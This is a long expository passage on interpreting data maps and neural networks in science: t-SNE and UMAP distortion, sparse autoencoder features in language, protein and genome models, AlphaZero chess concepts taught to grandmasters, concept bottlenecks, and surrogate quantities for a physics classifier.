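Chari and Pachter (2023) measured this distortion in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* by comparing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, where 1 means no overlap. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 cells. Some of the loss happens before the flattening. Biologists often reduce the data to 50 principal components first, and this step also preserved neighbours poorly. In one mouse embryo dataset, Chari and Pachter found about 2.5 million small groups in which the cells were all equally far from one another. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but on the map the groups looked equally scattered.

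Such distortions can change a scientific conclusion. Chari and Pachter merged data on pancreas cells from two experiments, once with each of two competing programs. In the full data, both programs mixed the cells about equally well. On the UMAP maps, one result looked well mixed and the other looked unmixed.

In their most famous example, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving distances as well as it could. The resulting map preserved the distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary and that the maps are "counter-productive" for exploring data.

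In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result but pointed out that both measures concern distance, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They checked whether a cell's ten nearest dots on the map were of the same cell type. For t-SNE and UMAP this was true more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and PCA. With every method, fewer than 40% of the ten were among the cell's nearest neighbours in the original data. Most of a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are therefore cells of the same type that weren't its nearest neighbours originally.

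This test could be circular, because the original studies had assigned the cell types by clustering, and Chari and Pachter had warned that standard software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and for the map. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells of known type. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while the elephant-shaped map and PCA did not.

Both sides agree that nobody should measure distances on these maps. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing those in the full data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, agree, and report that maps have revealed duplicated samples, wrong labels and unexpected clusters of retracted papers.

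Lause and colleagues think a map can suggest hypotheses, including how separable the clusters are, but Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map cannot reliably show this. Suppose points are 1 unit from members of their own cluster and 3 units from everything else, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. If we add 100 to both squared distances, the distances become 10.05 and 10.44, and the clusters almost disappear. But the extra 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, which cancels, so t-SNE can draw exactly the same map. Bergam and colleagues did this to real data on 2,638 blood cells and got an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters and a nearly indistinguishable map.

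They also prove that no finished t-SNE map can show an extreme outlier as extreme. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. This is a good reason not to use t-SNE to look for anomalies.

Despite these results, the clusters on a typical map can still be real. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates groups that are far enough apart. Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful, because random noise in thousands of variables adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance. But the gap between two clusters on the map is poor evidence of how different they are.

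The maps remain standard in single-cell biology, and much of the newest work tries to show readers where they are unreliable. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package that displays the distortion on the map itself. Looking at a map is not enough to judge it, since *MEDAL* (2026) found that poorly chosen settings often gave plausible maps of handwritten digits, even when they preserved less of the structure of images held back for testing. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) redrew maps after disturbing or resampling the data. It found that t-SNE generally preserved neighbourhoods better than UMAP, and that distances on the UMAP maps varied much more from one resample to the next. Redrawing a map from resampled data takes little effort, and a cluster that disappears in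 the process probably shouldn't be named.

### When the data really is close to flat

A sheet of paper rolled into a scroll takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Data with thousands of variables can also have a low intrinsic dimension if the variables change together, as many genes do when a cell matures.

Doimo (2025) explains how to estimate intrinsic dimension without drawing anything in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*. For each point, divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, and call the ratio $\mu$. In $d$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If the points are spread evenly over short distances, it follows that

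$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}.$$

The second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for half of the points on a curve, a quarter of those on a surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. So we can estimate the dimension $d$ from the observed ratios. Noise makes the estimate too high, because a noisy line looks like a band from close up. Doimo's version, Gride, also uses more distant neighbours to find a scale at which the noise matters less.

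An intrinsic dimension of 1 or 2 makes a good drawing possible but doesn't guarantee one. The surface of a globe has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but nobody can flatten it without tearing or stretching it. A scroll can be unrolled without either, yet when Chari and Pachter ran UMAP on one, it scrambled neighbouring points and sometimes broke the sheet into separate pieces.

The choice of method can greatly change what a map shows. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue, sampled over about 120 days of development. Development is mostly a single path. Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that keeps linked neighbours close together, recovered this path, and its first coordinate corresponded to developmental time. t-SNE broke the path into separate clusters, which a reader could easily mistake for distinct kinds of cell.

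### A curve inside a language model

One of the clearest examples of a drawable shape inside a network comes from the task of predicting line breaks. Many documents limit each line to a fixed number of characters. A language model that continues such a text has to track how full the current line is, although it receives the text as numbered chunks without their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, does this.

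Averaging a model's internal activity separately for each character count from 1 to 150 gave 150 points in representation space. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these points. In those six dimensions, the points lie along one twisting curve, and position along the curve corresponds to the character count. Averaging removes most of the activity unrelated to the count, so the 95% describes only how the model represents the count.

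By bending through six dimensions, the curve can keep neighbouring counts similar but distinguishable. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions, while a straight line would take only one but would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable.

The bends also help the model calculate. It has a second curve for line width, and components called attention heads rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A strong match therefore means the line is nearly full. Several heads respond at different distances from the end, and together they give the number of characters left. Later in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

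Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions that contain the curve, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next. In one prompt, the last line was 42 characters long, and the next word was too long to fit. When the team replaced the activity for 42 with the average activity for other counts, the model no longer predicted a line break. These results are good evidence of faithfulness, which a picture of the curve alone could not provide. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) later found a similar helix-like curve, and removing its top three directions sharply increased line-breaking errors.

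Gurnee and colleagues could easily have missed the curve. A simple linear formula predicts the character count from the model's activity almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), which could suggest that the model stores the count along one straight direction. Their first attempts to understand the model with such formulas went badly. They found the curve only after an automated search identified ten features, each active over its own range of counts. They warn that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for a known quantity that varies continuously. The character count was a good candidate because anyone can calculate it and use it to label every point on the curve.

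### From a map to a statement

The groups on a map usually come without labels. A biologist might see two clusters of cells and want to know which genes distinguish them. The obvious approach, subtracting one group's average from the other's, can leave hundreds of differences.

Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020) developed an alternative, Transitive Global Translations, in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*. They look for a short list of changes that would move one group onto another on the map. If $r$ is the function that turns a cell's measurements into a position on the map, they choose the changes $\delta$ to minimise

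$$\lVert r(\bar{x}_A + \delta) - \bar{r}_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

Here $\bar{x}_A$ is the average cell in group A and $\bar{r}_B$ is the average map position of group B. The first term is small if the changes move A's average cell close to B's average position on the map. The second penalises every change, so changes to variables that don't help stay at or near zero, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of changed variables. The method also keeps the explanations consistent by requiring the changes from A to B plus those from B to C to equal the changes from A to C.

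Plumb and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four variables. The first two are each close to 0 or 1, which creates four groups. The third is noise, and the fourth is a slightly noisy copy of the first. For one pair of groups, the two methods gave these changes:

| Method | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | −1.02 | 1.03 | −0.01 | −1.03 |
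| Plumb and colleagues | −0.99 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both lists move the points about equally well, but the new method leaves out the redundant copy. Keeping only the two largest entries in the first list would retain the copy and drop the original.

This kind of thresholding failed on real cells from the retina. To explain the difference between two clusters, Groups 3 and 17, Plumb and colleagues kept the 250 genes with the largest average differences and applied those changes to cells from Group 3. Most of the altered cells landed outside Group 17, and together they covered little of it. Using 250 genes chosen by the new method worked much better. A gene can have a large average difference without greatly affecting the map, and many small differences can matter together.

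The new method also stops working well if the list of variables is too short. Its performance fell sharply below five variables on a dataset of Boston house prices and below three on a heart disease dataset. For iris flowers, a single measurement was almost enough to separate the groups. These limits show roughly how complicated an explanation of each map has to be.

Adding the same changes to every point can move a group but can't make it wider or narrower, so the method can't fully explain a difference in spread. It also needs a formula for $r$, which ordinary t-SNE doesn't provide, so Plumb and colleagues used a neural network trained to draw similar maps. If that network exaggerates a cluster, the method will explain the exaggeration. The penalty favors short lists of variables, whether or not those variables are causes, so a biologist would still need an experiment to find out what makes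 the cells different.

Plumb and colleagues consider 250 genes few enough for a person to interpret. But people can keep only about four unrelated items in mind, so 250 genes are too many to hold at once unless the reader recognises a familiar process behind them.

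## Finding and naming the concepts inside a model

Sparse autoencoders are used to find patterns in a model's internal activity that a reader could treat as single concepts. They represent the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a layer's activity as a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary that may contain many thousands. People or language models then try to name the features.

Labeling each unit in a layer with a single concept usually fails because many units respond to several unrelated things. We should expect this if the network stores more features than it has units, along overlapping directions.

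### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the list of numbers in the layer for one input. In the standard form, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, the autoencoder computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, turns $x$ into $h$, which has one number for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction by its number in $h$ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to reduce

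$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The first term is small if the reconstruction is close to the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions.

Suppose a layer has only two internal numbers, and texts can be about sport, food or weather. The network stores these topics as three directions 120 degrees apart: sport is (0, 1), food is (0.87, −0.5) and weather is (−0.87, −0.5). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, and their constants are zero. The encoder measures how far a point lies along each direction and sets negative results to zero.

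| Text | $x$ | Along sport, food, weather | $h$ after ReLU | $\hat{x}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (0, 2) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Sport and food | (1.73, 1) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 |

The sport text is reconstructed perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference along the other two directions. The second text contains sport and food at strength 2 each, but the encoder reads both at half strength because they interfere with each other. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.2 for the first text and 1.2 for the second. Two numbers can therefore hold three features, as long as texts rarely contain more than one of them. In real layers, the directions overlap much less.

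The penalty makes features look slightly weaker than they are. If the encoder gives the sport text a value of 1.95 instead of 2, the error rises by 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005, so training favours the smaller value. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and use a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest numbers in $h$ and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) helped to popularise TopK, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses it for a network trained on brain recordings.

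### Why the dictionary is not unique

The features depend on the size of the dictionary, which researchers have to choose. A small dictionary might have one feature for tennis, while a larger one might have separate features for Wimbledon, tennis injuries and racket brands, an effect known as feature splitting. Both dictionaries may reconstruct the activity well, so the loss is a poor guide to which level of detail a scientist would find useful.

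Splitting can also make a broader feature miss some of the cases it should cover. Suppose "bird" and "penguin" are directions at right angles, and a text about penguins contains both at strength 1. Using both features adds 2 to the sum in the penalty. If the dictionary has a direction halfway between them, a single feature with strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, reconstructs the text just as well. Training tends to produce the description with the smaller penalty, which leaves the "bird" feature inactive on texts about penguins. Researchers call this absorption. Anyone who labels the "bird" feature "birds" will be wrong about penguins, and won't discover the mistake by checking a few dozen examples of other birds.

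The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features reappeared when they changed the random seed. TopK autoencoders were less stable than those with the penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity and shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. The 70% overlap that Peng and colleagues found is more encouraging, but they studied different models and compared dictionaries of different sizes. For now, it seems safest to treat a dictionary as one of several useful ways to describe a model's activity.

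### Writing a label and testing it

An autoencoder produces numbered features without names. To label one, a program collects texts that activate it strongly and others that don't activate it, and a language model describes what distinguishes the two groups. The program then tests the label on new texts. Given only the label and these texts, a language model predicts where the feature will be active, and the program compares the predictions with the actual activity.

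Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 new texts, and its label is "tennis". From the label, the language model picks out 40 texts, of which 38 do activate the feature. The predictions have a precision of 95% (38 of 40) but a recall of only 38% (38 of 100). A common way to combine the two is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

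which is about 0.54 here. Perhaps the feature responds strongly to tennis and weakly to every other ball game, so that "tennis" fits only its strongest examples. The labelling step makes this mistake likely, because it leaves out texts that activate the feature weakly. A test that also left them out would give the label a nearly perfect score, so the new texts need to cover the whole range of activity.

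Even a label that passes a fair test may describe nothing the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that label scores fail to separate trained language models from models whose parameters are still random. A random network still receives different words as different numbers, so its activity depends on which words are in the text. An autoencoder can find a "tennis" feature there, and the label will correctly describe when the feature is active, but the pattern comes from the text, not from training. High scores therefore mean little without a comparison, which is why *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders with random baselines. Researchers can also change a feature and see whether the model's output changes.

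### Known and unknown biology

Biologists have already catalogued many of the patterns in proteins, so they can check features against an existing list. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) did this with a small version of ESM-2, a model that treats a protein's chain of amino acids as text. The version had six layers of 320 units, and they expanded each layer into 10,420 features. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features correlated strongly with known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and far more features than original units matched a concept. According to PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, Simon and Zou also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write descriptions of features.

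Most of this recovers known biology. There were many more matching features than concepts, which suggests that many concepts were split across several features. Even in the best layer, about three-quarters of the features matched nothing in the catalogue. Some of these may reflect biology that nobody has described, and others may be artefacts of the autoencoder. Simon and Zou did show that changing a feature at some amino acids altered the model's predictions for others. They also propose using the labels to find gaps in databases. If a "binding site" feature is active on a protein with no recorded binding site, the record may be incomplete.

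Other groups use unexplained features as leads. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest that features from protein models can help generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) looks for such leads in nanobodies, small antibody fragments that drug developers want to stay folded at high temperatures. The team adapted a protein model to predict the temperature at which a nanobody unfolds, then trained an autoencoder on the model's internal activity. Features associated with high temperatures picked out amino acids already known to matter, including those that form stabilising chemical bonds, and some that nobody had linked to stability. The new ones are still candidates, and testing them would require making altered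 nanobodies and measuring the temperatures at which they unfold. The team relied heavily on experts to interpret each feature, so naming remains slow.

The genome model Evo 2 provides one of the best tests of a single named feature. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and its collaborators trained it on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from across the tree of life (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the autoencoder using a version of TopK that sets one limit for a whole batch of inputs (*Interpreting Evo 2*, 2025). For example, if the limit is an average of 10 features per position and the batch has 100 positions, the autoencoder keeps the 1,000 largest numbers wherever they occur. A complicated stretch of DNA can then have 30 active features and a simple one only two.

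Many of the resulting features matched known parts of genomes. Some marked the boundaries between exons, the stretches of a gene that cells keep when making a protein, and introns, the stretches they cut out. The researchers used these features to mark the exons and introns of the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data.

Another feature was active on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Bacteria also store short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences, in a kind of immune memory called CRISPR, and the feature was active on those pieces too. It stayed active when the researchers replaced the pieces with scrambled sequences. They took this as evidence that Evo 2 has learned to associate CRISPR with viruses and hasn't just memorised viral DNA. But it also means "viral DNA" isn't quite the right label for the feature, because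 the scrambled sequences didn't come from a virus.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. They scored each method on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The feature alone scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that used Evo 2's internal activity directly. The best conventional tool, geNomad, scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. The feature is therefore a real discovery about Evo 2 and a fairly good detector, but it loses some of what the model has learned and performs worse than a tool biologists already had.

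The same team reviewed by hand 305 regions that its genome models, working as ordinary classifiers, had flagged as viral but that were missing from the reference list. It judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. Many of the others seemed to be different kinds of mobile DNA, which resemble viruses. Accepting every flagged region as a new virus would have been wrong in most cases, though the reference list was also incomplete.

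Autoencoders have often disappointed on practical tasks like this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested their features on tasks such as recognising spam and hate speech, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results in 2025 and gave the research lower priority. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) responds that people should use the tool to discover concepts they didn't know to look for. This makes sense because training a classifier requires labelled examples. A biologist with 386 labelled prophages can train one directly, but she has no labels for a pattern nobody has noticed.

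Single features may also be the wrong unit for some biological concepts. Goodfire later found that Evo 2 represents the relationships between bacterial species on a curved surface, which is mostly flat but bends away from any single direction. An autoencoder can break such a shape into many pieces. In Claude, for example, it split the line-length curve into ten features, each covering a range of character counts. Someone labelling the pieces one by one could easily miss the simpler idea that connects them.

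### Hypotheses drawn from text

Suppose a newspaper wants to know which headlines attract clicks. It could use HypotheSAEs, a method by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, which *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) summarises in three steps. First, an autoencoder turns each headline into a list of features. A statistical model then selects the few that best predict clicks. For each of these, a language model compares headlines that activate the feature strongly with headlines that don't activate it, and turns the difference into a hypothesis, perhaps that headlines containing a question get more clicks.

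This could go wrong in the same way as the hip X-rays. If sports headlines contain more questions and sports pages have more readers, questions will predict clicks without causing any. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* changes the second step so that researchers can account for variables such as the newspaper section, but they have to name the right ones in advance.

Large dictionaries also produce many false leads. If none of 10,000 features is related to clicks, about 500 will still pass a test at the usual 5% threshold. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends combining this kind of search with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

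*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used labelled features to compare chatbots' answers. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or details than GPT-5 does, and the measured difference was 45.6 points. Researchers didn't need to suspect this difference beforehand to find it, and people can check it by reading the answers. Some other labels were much less helpful. One covers seven kinds of punctuation mark at the end of a sentence, phrase or piece of code, which applies to a lot of text and hardly counts as a concept.

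### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers have tested whether people can learn new chess concepts from a machine. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be read from its internal activity. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans lack.

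They did not use a sparse autoencoder. Their method starts from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible continuations, and the researchers compared the one it chose with a worse one it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal activity after $t$ moves of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^-$ the activity after $t$ moves of the worse one. They looked for a direction $v$ with

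$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t,$$

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of its entries as small as possible (and ignoring the useless solution in which every entry is zero). Such a direction stands for something that AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternative does, at every stage. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They also added worse continuations that branch off after a move or two, which makes it less likely that a direction satisfies the conditions by accident.

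This produced many candidates, a lot of which were familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues kept only those that another program could learn. For each candidate, they collected positions where the same inequalities held. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In some cases, 50 passes through a small set of examples improved the student as much as 250,000 rounds of AlphaZero's normal training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

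The remaining concepts also had to be new to humans. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions along which the activity varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first $k$ directions of each set. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2.$$

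A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The score is relative, so a concept that passes could still appear in human games, but less clearly. The score also depends on how AlphaZero's network represents those games, so the result might differ with another network.

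Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase used four puzzles per concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or description of any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

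| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. Their results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the split of eight, three and two implies at least 0.3 if the concepts are treated as independent. The improvement is probably still real, but much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

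The study also can't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, they may just have started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas. In the experiment with student programs, some students studied random AlphaZero positions as a control. Giving some grandmasters unrelated puzzles would have served the same purpose, but with only four participants it would have told us little. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right.

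In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, though the detour seems to waste time. Several moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, but here it leaves White better because Black's pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

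### Concepts that have no word

It is hard to say what those two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats for long-term ends and often improving the placement of pieces, but they warn that this description may not be complete. They also compared it with named concepts and found it related to gaining space on the board and recapturing pieces. These descriptions relate the concept to familiar ideas but don't define it.

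There may be many such concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may represent concepts that people lack, although they could also represent the human concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

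Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it resemble old ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, a co-author of the chess study, build on this by proposing new words that people and models can share. They add each word to a language model's vocabulary as a new list of numbers, and train only that list until the word reliably produces the intended behaviour. People can then use the word in their requests.

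This gives the machine a usable word, but people also have to learn what it means. The chess lessons suggest how, since the grandmasters learned from examples and then had to recognise new cases. People would need at least that much support to learn a coined word. Some words, like "sidewalktree", would still come up too rarely to be worth learning. If another random seed would have produced a different set of features, it makes sense to wait before adding any of them to the dictionary.

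### Making a model predict through named concepts

We can also build a model that has to use named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which concepts are present in an image, then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. For a photograph of a bird, it might predict "yellow legs" and "blue wings", then use these to classify the bird as a barn swallow. The explanation is part of the calculation, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

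Experts or language models usually choose the concepts in advance, and their choices may not suit the task. Antonio De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan instead take the concepts from a model that has already learned the task, as MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) reports. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the model. A language model that can also read images describes each feature in plain words and marks which images contain it. The researchers use these marks to train a new module to recognise the concepts, then insert it into the original model. Each prediction can use only five concepts, about as many as people can keep in mind.

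This method was more accurate than the leading concept bottleneck models on tasks such as identifying bird species and skin lesions, and its concepts fitted the images better. But it relies on automatic labels, which can be wrong. If the language model marks the wrong images as having "blue wings", the module will learn some other feature, and the explanation will still call it "blue wings".

Concept bottlenecks also suffer from information leakage, which means a score carries information beyond the concept it names. Suppose the module reports "blue wings" as a score between 0 and 1. Training rewards accurate answers, so the model may learn to use 0.83 for one species and 0.79 for another, even if their wings are equally blue. Allowing only five concepts reduces how much information can leak, and De Santis and colleagues are considering further bottlenecks to block more of it. Models without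 a bottleneck are still more accurate than theirs, so at least some of what a network learns about birds and skin lesions is lost when each prediction must pass through five named concepts.

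## Replacing a model with known quantities, formulas or rules

Researchers can also leave a model unchanged and build a simpler one, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The surrogate might be a combination of a few quantities that scientists already understand, a short formula, or a list of if-then rules. A surrogate that closely matches the model's outputs shows what is enough to reproduce them, but not necessarily how the model computes them.

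### Finding the quantities behind a classifier

Faucett and colleagues investigated whether a single missing quantity could explain the W-jet network's small lead over the six quantities that physicists had designed. They trained a similar network on the same simulated jets, and it reached an AUC of 0.9531, compared with 0.9504 for the six quantities combined. They then searched thousands of other quantities for one that would close the gap.

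The search needs a measure of whether two classifiers make the same decisions. The scores themselves are a poor guide, since doubling every score would not change which jets look most like W jets. What matters is which of two jets scores higher. For a W jet $x$ and an ordinary jet $x'$, the decision ordering of two classifiers $f$ and $g$ is 1 if they put the jets in the same order and 0 if they put them in opposite orders. The average over all such pairs is

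$$\mathrm{ADO}[f,g] = \frac{1}{N_W N_O}\sum_{x}\sum_{x'} \Theta\big((f(x)-f(x'))\,(g(x)-g(x'))\big).$$

Here $N_W$ and $N_O$ are the numbers of W jets and ordinary jets, and $\Theta$ is 0 if the product inside it is negative and 1 otherwise. An average of 1 means the classifiers always agree about the order, and 0.5 means their orders are unrelated. An average of 0 is as good as 1, because reversing one of the scales makes the orders identical.

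Suppose we have two W jets, W1 and W2, and two ordinary jets, O1 and O2, and want to know how well a single quantity imitates a network.

| Pair | Network's scores | Values of the quantity | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 and O1 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 12 and 20 | No |
| W1 and O2 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 12 and 5 | Yes |
| W2 and O1 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 30 and 20 | No |
| W2 and O2 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 30 and 5 | Yes |

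The average decision ordering is 2/4, or 0.5. Both classifiers have an AUC of 0.75, because each ranks the W jet higher in three of the four pairs. The network wrongly ranks O1 above W2, while the quantity wrongly ranks O1 above W1. Two classifiers can therefore have the same AUC even when their decisions are unrelated.

To improve the imitation, we would now look only at the two pairs marked "No". A good second quantity would rank W1 above O1 and O1 above W2, as the network does. Faucett and colleagues repeat three steps:

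1. Collect the pairs that the network and the current set of quantities put in different orders.
2. On those pairs alone, calculate the average decision ordering between the network and every candidate, and add the best candidate to the set.
3. Train a new, smaller network to combine the enlarged set, and compare it with the original network.

Looking only at misordered pairs stops the search from choosing quantities that repeat what the set already contains. The search copies the network's ordering even where it is wrong, such as ranking O1 above W2, because some ordinary jets look just like W jets and even the best possible classifier would get some pairs wrong. When Faucett and colleagues used the correct labels to guide the search instead, it kept returning to these pairs, and the AUC never rose above 0.951.

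Their 7,545 candidates were energy flow polynomials. These formulas take groups of pixels, multiply powers of their shares of the jet's energy by powers of the distances between them, and add up the results. The best candidate was

$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} (z_a z_b z_c z_d)^2\, \sqrt{\theta_{ad}\,\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{bc}},$$

where $z_a$ is pixel $a$'s share of the energy and $\theta_{ab}$ is the distance between pixels $a$ and $b$. A term is zero unless $a$, $b$ and $c$ are in three different places, so the formula responds to energy that does not fit into two tight clumps. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the energetic pixels.

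Adding this seventh quantity raised the AUC to 0.9528, which recovers nearly all of the network's advantage. But with or without it, the quantities put about 97% of pairs in the same order as the network. The third-ranked candidate, a count of the pixels that contain any energy, worked almost as well as the winning formula (0.9525). Faucett and colleagues suggest that the formula sharpens the test for a W jet, while the count helps to recognise ordinary jets. We can't tell from the scores which of these, if either, resembles what the network does.

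A more conventional list of candidates would have left out the winning formula. Physicists usually prefer quantities that stay the same when a particle splits into two that travel in the same direction, because theory can predict them more reliably. The squared energy shares in the winning formula change in such a split, since a single particle with all the energy contributes 1, while two with half each contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The best candidate that stays the same ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507. If the team had searched only candidates of that kind, they might have concluded that no single quantity could explain the gap.

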